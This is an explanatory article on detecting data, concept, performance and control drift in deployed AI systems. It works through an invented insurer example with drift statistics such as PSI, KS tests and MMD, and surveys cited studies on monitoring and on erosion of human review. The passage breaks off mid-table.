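# Data, concept, performance and control drift in deployed AI systems

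## What is monitored after deployment, and the four kinds of drift

Drift is a change from the conditions under which the owner of a deployed AI system tested and approved it. Before releasing a system that reads mammograms, scores loan applications or sorts insurance claims, for example, someone gathers evidence that it works well enough. This is usually its accuracy on past cases, and sometimes also a trial in which staff check its outputs. After release, the cases that reach the system can change (data drift), and so can the right answer for a given kind of case (concept drift). Measured results can get worse (performance drift), and the people responsible for catching the system's mistakes can start to catch fewer of them (control drift). The first three terms are standard in machine learning, though writers use them loosely. Control drift is a newer term and has no settled meaning.

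### Why approval evidence ages

A trained model is a long list of numbers, its weights, which stay the same until someone retrains or replaces the model. But test results also depend on the model's surroundings, so a test passed in January may not still hold in December. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the views of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, gives an example from breast screening. A software update to the mammography machines changed the images, and an AI system's recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, rose threefold even though the AI model had not changed.

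In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed systems, Srivastava (2026) states the general principle that a test result applies only to the configuration that someone tested, under similar conditions and for a limited time. This configuration includes the model's prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, including any human approval step. Srivastava says the method as a whole is untested, but the principle does not depend on the rest of it.

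Ageing of this sort is easy to miss because, unlike a broken web server, which produces error messages, a model that no longer fits its surroundings still returns well-formed answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent failures. It reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources on monitoring, which means collecting data from a running system to judge whether it still works as expected. It sorts what can be monitored into five layers: the preparation of data, the model's own inputs and outputs, the multi-step behaviour of AI agents, the computing infrastructure, and the business process that uses the results. Most monitoring concentrates on the model's inputs and outputs, and none of the 94 sources covered the entire system. There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach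 or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live use.

When a system is built on another company's language model, the model's weights may change after deployment. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes that can alter the system's behaviour even if the host application's code stays the same. The provider may release a new version, the product team may edit a prompt template, or someone may update the documents the model uses to answer questions. The buyer may get little warning. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns fairness audits of such models, found that none of the provider contracts it examined guaranteed stability or notice for a particular model, and all of them reserved the right to discontinue one. When a model is replaced, evidence about the old one no longer applies because the new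 one is a different system. Drift is a harder case because the system looks the same.

### An invented insurer

An invented example helps distinguish the four kinds of drift. An insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, a model recommends either immediate payment or an investigation, and it gets 1,000 (10%) wrong and 9,000 right. Staff review every recommendation before it takes effect. They catch 800 (80%) of the errors and miss 200. They also wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations, which adds 180 new mistakes.

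After review, 380 of 10,000 claims (3.8%) are decided wrongly. Reviewers intervene 980 times, an intervention rate of 9.8%, and 800 of those interventions are justified. The insurer approved the system on these figures. The data and conditions behind them (that season's claims, those reviewers, that workload) form the reference period, the baseline against which the insurer will judge every later month. The 3.8% error rate made the system acceptable, and it depends on both the model and the reviewers. If the reviewers stopped paying attention, the error rate would return to 10% even if the model and the claims stayed the same.

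### Inputs, correct outputs and late labels

Let X stand for the input, everything the model receives about a claim: the amount, the type of damage, the age of the policy, the customer's description. Let Y stand for the correct output, here the route that the claim ought to take. Y is not the model's recommendation. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of claim and correct route occurs, and the rules of probability split it into two factors:

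P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the frequency of each sort of claim. P(Y|X) is the probability that each route is the correct one for a given sort of claim. The equation is an identity, so any change in the joint distribution must involve a change in P(X), which is data drift, a change in P(Y|X), which is concept drift, or both.

The model's error rate depends on both factors. If f(x) is the model's recommendation for a claim x, then

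error rate = Σ P(X = x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x),

where the sum runs over all possible claims. Suppose that the insurer's claims are 80% motor claims, on which the model errs 5% of the time, and 20% water damage, on which it errs 30% of the time. The overall rate is 4% + 6% = 10%, as at approval. In a wet winter the share of water damage doubles to 40%. The model is exactly as good as before on each type of claim, and yet its error rate rises to 3% + 12% = 15%. That is the effect of data drift alone. Now suppose instead that the mix stays put, but a new kind of staged accident makes immediate payment the wrong route for some motor claims that look ordinary, and the error rate on motor claims goes from 5% to 10%. The overall rate becomes 8% + 6% = 14%, this time from concept drift. A dry winter, with less water damage, would have been data drift too, and would have lowered the error rate.

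The insurer needs to know Y to compute any of these error rates. Practitioners call the known correct outputs labels, or ground truth, and labels tend to come late. The insurer learns that it should have investigated a claim when an investigation closes, a customer appeals or an auditor reopens the file. It may never learn this about a claim that it pays at once and doesn't look at again. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, starts performance monitoring only once the actual sales figures are complete, because a low error measured against partial figures can give false assurance. The insurer runs the same risk if, as seems likely, its simplest cases close first.

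Labels also cost money, because someone with the right expertise has to supply them. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors designed to need labels for only part of the data, and found that the best still needed labels for 5% of a data stream on average and in some cases for all of it.

The distinctions between kinds of drift matter more when the correct answers, or labels, arrive late. Many classic drift detectors assume that each label arrives shortly after the prediction. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (Omar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) points out that under this assumption there is no need to tell the types apart, because one detector that tracks the model's errors will pick up all of them. However, such a detector does not identify which type has occurred, and the repair depends on the type. An insurer that waits six months for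 its labels has to rely in the meantime on whatever it can observe sooner.

### The four kinds side by side

| Kind of drift | What changes | Data needed to see it | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The distribution of the system's inputs, P(X) | Inputs from the reference period and recent inputs; no labels | As soon as enough new cases have come in |
| Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y∣X) | Inputs together with their labels | After the labels arrive, unless someone knows of a cause, such as a new rule |
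| Performance drift | A measured result, such as accuracy or calibration, which declines against its value at approval and stays down | The system's outputs together with labels | After the labels arrive, and after long enough to rule out one bad month |
| Control drift | Human oversight in practice: fewer, shallower or later reviews, and fewer justified interventions than the approved design assumed | Review records; for missed errors, also labels or known mistakes placed in the queue | Skipped or hurried reviews show in the records at once; missed errors show at the next test or when labels arrive |

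Calibration, in the third row, is the match between a model's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the claims it gives a 30% chance of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent.

The four kinds of drift can occur together. Data drift and concept drift are changes in the world that the system faces, while performance drift is a result that either can cause but neither guarantees. *Phorecaster365* treats drift indicators as reasons to investigate because inputs can shift without making predictions worse, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change even when the inputs are stable. Control drift can happen while the other three indicators stay flat if the insurer measures performance on the model's own recommendations. If it measures the final decisions instead, a decline in reviewing will look like a decline in performance.

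A change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each correct output, has no row of its own. Statisticians call it prior probability shift when P(Y) changes while the cases within each class look as they did before. Suppose that 20% of claims ought to go to investigation, and that a receipt is missing from 30% of those claims and from 5% of the others. Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X),

then gives the chance that a claim with a missing receipt deserves investigation: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. If the share of claims that deserve investigation rises to 30%, the same sum gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035), or 72%. Missing receipts have also become more common, up from 10% of claims to 12.5%. So a prior shift disturbs both factors at once. The insurer would see some data drift and, when the labels came in, some concept drift, although all that had happened was that more people were submitting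 doubtful claims.

Rotalinti and colleagues call a change in P(Y) "target drift" and count it as a form of data drift. Their medical examples include the jump in pneumonia during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts drift by its causal origin and uses "target drift" for a change that can lower accuracy without altering the inputs. That is closer to the table's definition of concept drift.

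### One name, several meanings

Pham and colleagues complain that the literature uses "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably. A change in P(X) alone is called dataset shift, virtual concept drift or type I concept drift. A change in P(Y|X) alone is called real concept drift or type II, and a change in both is type III. Authors often omit "virtual" and "real", so a paper on concept drift may be about either. Pham and colleagues define data drift and concept drift more strictly than the table does, because they require the other factor to stay constant, while the table allows both kinds in the same month.

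Pham and colleagues observe that many methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that the relationship between inputs and outcomes tends to change when the inputs do. Such a tool would raise no alarm for the staged accidents, because the new claims look like ordinary motor claims.

"Model drift" is used even less consistently. In industry it usually means falling performance. JumpCloud's *What Is Model Drift in AI?*, a software vendor's explainer, defines it as the degradation of predictive accuracy over time. The AI assurance firm Resaro lists rising error rates, declining metrics and changed input patterns together as signs of drift, which mixes causes with results. Omar and colleagues, however, first describe concept drift as a decline in accuracy and later give "model drift" as another name for real concept drift. Rotalinti and colleagues also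 classify concept drift under model drift, which for them covers the case where a manufacturer deliberately changes the threshold at which a device reports a positive result. Under the definitions in the table, a new threshold is a change to the system, not a kind of drift.

### Where the terms come from

Concept drift has been a research topic in data mining for decades. The usual reference is a 2014 survey by João Gama and colleagues, "A survey on concept drift adaptation", in *ACM Computing Surveys*. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) credits it with establishing the taxonomy, and Omar and colleagues take their distinction between virtual and real drift from it. The early detectors came from work on data streams. *TRACE* (2026) describes two of them. The Drift Detection Method raises an alarm when a classifier's error rate passes a statistical threshold, and a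 method by Kifer and colleagues compares a reference window of data with a recent one. Both methods monitor a single model. These researchers paid little attention to the people who approve systems and must decide whether to go on trusting them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) finds that research on drift detection, on late labels and on the quality of evidence for governance has developed largely as three separate literatures.

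Control drift, in the sense of eroding human oversight, appears to have no standard definition and no single work that introduced it. The phrase has an established but different use in computer security. AWS's *Types of governance drift*, part of the manual for a service that administers cloud accounts, applies it to security controls that no longer match their expected configuration. *Control Drift*, a glossary entry from NHIMG, which publishes on the security of machine identities, uses the term more broadly for any control that remains written down while its enforcement becomes inconsistent across applications. It also notes that vendors define the term differently.

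The insurer could experience either kind of control drift. If an engineer switches off the rule that holds each payment until a reviewer signs it off, that is control drift in the security sense, and an automatic comparison of settings would find it. If the rule stays on but reviewers start signing off each claim after a few seconds, the settings still match those the insurer approved, so the comparison would find nothing. Only this second case fits the table's definition of control drift.

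Several sources describe parts of the same problem under other names, and all of them observe that a human check can lose its effect while it remains formally in place. Another entry in the NHIMG glossary, "AI control-plane drift", describes decision-making that gradually shifts to AI tools from the teams who formally own a system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for review that loses its substance because AI agents act faster than people can check them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which users grow accustomed to confirmation prompts and approve without looking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) is about the loss of skill in people who supervise work they no longer do. Futurium's *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, a post on a European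 Commission discussion site, includes drift in human judgment under "governance drift", a phrase that AWS uses for changes to accounts and access policies. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) comes closest to a formal measure, with an indicator that falls as more decisions go through without meaningful human review.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that regulators often use interchangeably. It defines control as operational, acting before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect and remedy failures or to create incentives against them. The paper acknowledges that the same human check can be either, depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. Inspectors at the end of an automated production line provide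 oversight if the system is only the line, but they are a control if the system includes them.

Like the inspectors, the insurer's reviewers act before a recommendation takes effect, and the insurer approved the model and the reviewers as one arrangement, so "control" is a fair name for what they do. Laws and standards mostly use the term "human oversight" for both this and later checks. The table keeps that term and defines it to cover any point at which a person can override, stop or correct an output. Having a person at that point is not enough. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after a seeded-error test, which places known mistakes among the real cases at a realistic workload and counts how many the reviewers find. The insurer's approved design assumed that reviewers would check all 10,000 recommendations with a catch rate of 80%, meaning they would detect and correct 80% of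 the errors. Control drift is a departure from those two figures in practice, even if the procedure manual still requires them.

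## Data drift: detecting change in the inputs

Methods for detecting data drift use different mathematics but follow the same procedure. The insurer chooses a reference window, a set of claims from the reference period, and a current window, such as last month's claims. It chooses a statistic, a number that grows as the two windows become less alike. Then it sets a threshold and raises an alarm whenever the statistic exceeds it.

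### Choosing the windows

The reference window can stay fixed or move forward in time. If it stays fixed, the insurer compares every month with the claims it used to approve the system, so an alarm suggests that the approval evidence may no longer apply. If it moves, the insurer compares each month with the one before. That works for sudden changes, but a slow drift may never make two neighbouring months different enough to trigger an alarm, even if the claims change a great deal over two years.

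A fixed reference window should cover the ordinary cycles of the business. An insurer that approved its system on summer claims will find drift every winter. If the reference window spans a full year, the insurer can at least compare each January's claims with those from the January in that window. Shorter cycles matter too. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors on data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. One stretch of data produced a spike in every test before they had introduced any drift, which they attributed to the site's daily traffic cycle.

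### The population stability index

The statistic that credit-risk teams use most is the population stability index (PSI), as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues report in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The analyst divides a feature, such as claim size, into bins. If p is the share of reference cases in a bin and q is the share of current cases, then

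PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p),

where the sum runs over the bins. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The PSI is zero only if all the shares are identical. Suppose that the insurer sorts its claims by size and finds the following:

| Claim size | Reference share | May share | May term | November share | November term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
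| Small | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| PSI | | | 0.06 | | 0.24 |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the usual alarm level of 0.2 a common industry heuristic. At that level, November triggers an alarm but May doesn't. An older rule, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and higher values as a substantial change. Under this rule, November counts as a small change.

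The formula fails when a bin is empty in one window, because the logarithm becomes infinite. The analyst can merge bins or switch to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each window with the average of the two. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) found that this divergence raises fewer false alarms than the PSI in small samples but misses more changes. With 200 cases per window, it detected 27% of simulated changes, while the PSI detected 32%.

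### What chance alone produces

Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu, building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, give its approximate distribution in that case. With B bins, n reference cases and m current cases, the PSI behaves like a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so without drift

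expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With 10 bins and 100 cases per window, this comes to 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Chance alone therefore brings the insurer almost to the alarm level of 0.2, and roughly a third of comparisons would exceed it with no drift. With 10,000 cases per window, the expected value is only 0.0018, so a fixed threshold of 0.2 gives a small insurer far more false alarms than a large one. For the approximation to hold, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller window and at least five expected cases in every bin.

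The insurer can instead calculate a threshold for its own sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that works for the PSI and most similar statistics. The insurer assumes that the reference shares are the true ones, draws a random sample as large as the current window, and computes the statistic. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated results exceed. A result above the threshold is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

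But a statistically significant change can be very small. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a 0.15% probability of a difference that large arising by chance, yet few practitioners would call the population unstable. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore propose measures that do not depend on the number of cases. One divides the change in each bin by the bin's natural spread, √(p(1 − p)), and averages the results, weighting each bin by its reference share. The result is 0.01 for the customers above, and they suggest 0.1 as the threshold for a change that matters in practice. The insurer's May claims score 0.15, so the change would count as material on this measure, although it passes as negligible on the PSI.

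Another measure is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. May overlaps with the reference period by 90% and November by 80%, and a manager can understand these figures without knowing statistics. An insurer might reasonably act only when a change is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, because small windows can show large differences by chance and large windows can make trivial differences significant.

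### Tests for one feature and for many

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible claim amount, the analyst compares the share of reference claims at or below that amount with the same share of current claims. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In May, 80% of reference claims but only 70% of current ones are small or medium, so the gap is at least 10 percentage points. The 5% significance threshold is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), or 19 points with 100 claims per window and 1.9 points with 10,000. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues calculate in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) that with 332,000 cases per window, a gap of a third of a point is enough to reach the threshold. The KS test suits a single numerical feature, such as the claim amount or the model's own risk score. The PSI is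 better for categories with no natural order, such as the channel through which a claim arrived.

Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are large and half come from new policies, with claim size and policy age unrelated in the reference period. Later, every large claim comes from a new policy and every small claim from an old one. Half the claims are still large and half still come from new policies, so a test on either feature alone detects no change. Pullu and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Hinder and colleagues in which separate KS tests on each feature did little better than chance at detecting this kind of drift.

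Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two cases, typically close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the windows.

If nothing has changed, claims resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, and the MMD is close to zero. To set the threshold, the analyst pools all the claims, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this a few hundred times. The test signals drift if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. MMD is a good choice when the relationships between features matter and the samples are moderate in size. Because it compares every pair of cases, the computation grows with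 the square of the sample size. An approximation called random Fourier features turns each case into a few hundred numbers and compares only their averages, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of cases.

The classifier two-sample test, which *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) attributes to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), checks for drift by testing whether a classifier can tell current claims from reference claims. The analyst marks each claim as "reference" or "current", trains a classifier on half of the claims to predict the mark, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed and the windows are the same size, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 held-out claims, an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*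 (2026), which concerns the road conditions used to test self-driving cars, instead sets the threshold by shuffling the marks, much as one does for MMD.

This test works well with many features of different types. The analyst can also look at the claims that the classifier most confidently marks as current and see what is new about them. However, half of the data goes into training, so the test is weak when current cases are scarce.

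### Fifty features, every week

Suppose each claim has 50 features and the insurer tests each one weekly at the 5% level. With no drift, it will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week on average, or 130 a year. If the features are independent of one another, 92% of weeks will have at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.1% level, and the chance of any false alarm in a given week is at most 5%. However, real changes have to be larger to be detected. For a KS test with 10,000 claims per window, the gap needed to raise an alarm grows from 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points, an increase the insurer can easily tolerate. With 100 claims, it grows from 19 to 28 percentage points.

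That accounts for testing many features, but not for testing every week. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the insurer should still expect two or three weeks with a false alarm every year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show how checking the data repeatedly causes this problem. They simulated a stream of weighted coin flips and computed a conventional bound on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it after each new flip, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon rose above 10%.

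One could also divide the error budget over time, but this leaves almost nothing for later tests. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, a lifetime budget of 5% allows about 3% in the first week and 0.001% in the 52nd, before any division among features. They prefer sequential tests, which use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so an analyst can check as often as they like and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

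With a fixed reference window, all the weekly tests share the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too few large claims, every later week will seem to have too many, and false alarms will come in long runs that look much like lasting drift.

### Text, images and agent tasks

A claim may include a written description and photographs, which have no obvious bins. The analyst usually uses a neural network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar content, and then runs MMD or a classifier test on the embeddings. *LOTTERY* (2026), for example, tests images using the values in a network's second-to-last layer, with many reference images and very few current ones.

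Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) take a similar approach to text in *ASK-NN*. For each reference item, they find the nearest neighbours across both samples and count how many are also reference items. If the samples have drifted apart, the count is higher than expected by chance. On large samples, the method ran faster than MMD and needed less memory. They apply it to detecting machine-written text and unsupported statements by language models, so its value for routine monitoring is still an open question. They also note that adjacent words depend on one another, while most of these tests assume independent observations. The insurer would therefore do better to compute one embedding per description than to treat every word as a separate observation.

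Embeddings have two weaknesses as a monitoring tool. An alarm shows that the descriptions have changed but not how, and if a supplier updates the embedding model, every embedding changes even though the claims haven't, so the insurer has to recompute the reference embeddings with the new model. A cruder method avoids the first problem by sorting descriptions into topics, such as burst pipes, theft and storm damage, and computing a PSI on the topic shares. The shares show which topic has grown, but a kind of claim that nobody anticipated may end up under "other".

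AI agents work in several steps and use tools such as databases, search engines or payment systems. The insurer can monitor the requests agents receive like any other text. It can also track what agents do, including the share of calls that go to each tool, the number of steps per task and the usual order of calls. Naveed and colleagues recommend monitoring these steps as well as the final answer, because an agent can loop, make unnecessary calls or take an unsafe action and still give a correct answer.

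Tool-call patterns measure data drift only indirectly. An agent may start calling the payment system more often because customers are asking for different things, or because someone has edited its prompt. The insurer can separate the two by rerunning a fixed set of old requests. If the pattern has changed on those as well, the cause is in the system or its tools. Naveed and colleagues found that most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from practitioners' publications and vendors' claims.

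### How well the detectors work

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift detectors in a study that later researchers still use as a benchmark. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and kept part of each as a reference. They altered the rest by adding noise, rotating or shifting the pictures, making small changes designed to fool a classifier, or removing images of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran each detector on between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set, over five random splits of the data, and tested for change at the 5% significance level. The table gives the percentage of cases in which selected detectors raised an alarm.

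| Detector | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

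Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. The best results came from applying those tests to the output probabilities of an existing classifier for the main task. This is convenient for the insurer, which already has its model's scores. The size of the change mattered at least as much as the method. With 1,000 images, the best KS method detected 96% of large changes but only 40% of small ones, and it missed light noise nine times out of ten even with 10,000 images.

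Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this experiment and reproduced the original figures to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then compared five detectors on a Trendyol table with 137.5 million rows of shopping data. They changed only a label they had constructed, which the detectors processed together with the other columns. The results therefore show how well the detectors can detect a change somewhere in a very large table, and are not strictly a test of input drift.

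When the change affected between 5% and 10% of all labels, MMD with random Fourier features raised an alarm in 80.4% of the stretches with drift and 3.2% of those without. When the change affected less than 0.6% of labels, it detected no drift. The 3.2% is slightly optimistic because Pullu and colleagues calculated it partly from stretches they had also used to set the threshold. They also ran each scenario only once.

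The KS tests, which had worked well on images, raised an alarm on every section of the table, whether or not it had drifted. Two columns held ID numbers, one with 5.9 million distinct values, and the reference and current samples covered different ranges of them. The resulting gap was more than three times as large as the gap from the real change. Pullu and colleagues haven't yet established whether the sampling or the number of distinct values caused the problem. Removing such columns and sampling both windows in the same way would guard against both possible causes.

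### The harmless-shift objection

The main criticism of all these methods is that they detect changes without showing whether they are harmful, which is what a system's owner wants to know. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should go off only when a shift makes the model noticeably worse, because needless alarms cause delays and expense. In an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, detectors could distinguish photographs of objects taken from two different ranges of angles, but the classifier handled both equally well. Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, in part because the sixes lean slightly differently.

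Eck and colleagues observed the same thing in live use. They monitored three models that forecast sales for retailers during March 2022. Every KS test was highly significant, yet forecast accuracy stayed stable. They acknowledge that the data covered less than a month and no model deteriorated, so they could not find out whether input drift would have preceded a real decline.

The insurer's figures show that the PSI is only loosely tied to harm. In the wet winter, water damage doubled from 20% to 40% of claims and the model's error rate rose from 10% to 15%, but the PSI for claim type was 0.196, just below the alarm level. If a dry winter had instead cut water damage to 4% of claims, the error rate would have fallen to 6%, but the PSI would have been 0.29, high enough to set off the alarm. The PSI measures how far the mix of claims has moved and does not reflect which claims the model gets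 wrong most often.

An input can change even when the people it describes have not. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's records for marketing purposes. Every customer now has one more enquiry and looks riskier to the model, though their actual risk is the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues leave such cases out of their study and note that a stability measure cannot distinguish them from a real change in the population. The drift here is harmless in itself, but it makes the model overstate risk, so it would be wrong to dismiss every shift that has a trivial cause.

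Despite this objection, inputs are worth monitoring because they are often the earliest evidence available. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs at least some labels to measure harm. According to Solozobov, labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. A bank that waits for them may lend for a year with a model that no longer suits its applicants. Newer methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), try to estimate the harm before labels arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that likewise raises an alarm only when a shift increases the model's error too much.

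The reply justifies monitoring the inputs, but not retraining or withdrawing a model whenever they change. A month without alarms does not prove that the model is still accurate, since input monitoring cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. An alarm is most useful for deciding which cases are worth labelling. Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the cases that a classifier two-sample test most confidently marks as current, having an expert label them, and checking the model's answers. In their experiments, this took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the labels needed to label every case. The insurer might have an experienced adjuster review 50 such claims within days of an alarm. Because those claims are the least typical of the reference period, their error rate may well overstate the error rate across the whole portfolio, and a second, random sample would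 show by how much.

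## Concept drift: detecting change in what the inputs imply

Under concept drift, the correct output for a given input changes. For example, fraudsters learn which claims an insurer pays immediately and imitate them, so an ordinary-looking claim is more likely to be fraudulent than before. A medical society revises its definition of sepsis, so readings that did not count as sepsis last year now do. A shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, so its chatbot's answer of "30 days" is now wrong, even though customers ask the question in the same words as before.

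The cause is often a variable missing from the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of concept drift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, changes in the inputs are more common, because people label different images consistently. Suppose 42% of the motor claims from one dishonest garage are fraudulent, against 2% of all other motor claims, and the claim form doesn't record the garage. If the garage's share of claims grows from 5% to 12.5%, the overall fraud rate rises from 4% to 7%, and nothing on the form explains the increase. If the form did record the garage, the same event would be data drift, and a test on that column could detect it.

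### How the change unfolds

The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. The shop's new return period is abrupt drift, since every answer after a certain date is wrong. Fraud usually changes gradually, with old and new schemes running side by side for months. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages. As repair prices slowly rise, for example, so does the correct estimate for the same dent. In recurring drift, an earlier relationship returns, often seasonally. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve "concept drift" for continuous change and call an abrupt change "concept shift".

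The form of the drift determines which labelled cases to compare. After an abrupt change with a known date, a small sample of later cases may be enough. For gradual and recurring drift, the insurer has the same choice of reference window as with data drift. If an old relationship returns every winter, the insurer might also keep last winter's model.

Drift can also affect only part of the input space. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, contrast global drift, such as that following a major system reconfiguration, with local drift, such as that caused by a fault in a single machine. Local drift is harder to detect because the unchanged cases dilute it. If fraud rises from 4% to 7% in a tenth of all claims and stays at 4% in the rest, the overall rate rises only to 4.3%.

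### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

No method that uses only the inputs can detect concept drift while the distribution of inputs stays the same. The proof is short. Imagine two insurers, A and B, whose motor claims follow the same distribution P(X). At A, 4% of them are fraudulent, as at approval. At B, the rate has risen to 7%. A label-free detector is a rule that turns a batch of claims into either an alarm or no alarm. Both insurers draw their batches from the same distribution, so the rule raises an alarm equally often at each:

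P(alarm at B) = P(alarm at A).

Any alarm at A is false, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate detects the real drift at B only 5% of the time, no matter how many claims it processes. Monitoring the deployed model's scores or confidence doesn't help, because the model computes both from the claims. Monitoring disagreement between several models doesn't help either, unless someone has retrained one of them on recent labels.

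*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) limits label-free detection to cases where the inputs change, either alone or together with concept drift. When both occur, the detector responds only to the change in the inputs.

The difficulty remains when the inputs do change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even if we know the entire joint distribution at approval and the entire current distribution of inputs, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's current accuracy only under assumptions that leave exactly one possible P(Y|X).

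The insurer's missing receipts illustrate the result. At approval, a model that investigates exactly the claims without a receipt would have had an error rate of 18%. The share of claims without a receipt has since risen from 10% to 12.5%. If P(Y|X) has stayed the same, the model's error rate is now 18.6%. If the cause is instead a prior shift, with 30% of claims deserving investigation rather than 20%, the error rate is 24.5%. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

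### Assumptions that let proxies help

A proxy is a measure the insurer can compute without labels and use in place of one that needs them. Every proxy for concept drift relies on an assumption about how the world changes.

| Assumption | What the insurer can then do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y∣X) has stayed the same | Reweight old labelled claims to match the current mix, and estimate current accuracy | Under any concept drift |
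| Claims within each class look as they did before | Infer the current share of each class from the inputs, and P(Y∣X) from that | When fraudsters change their methods |
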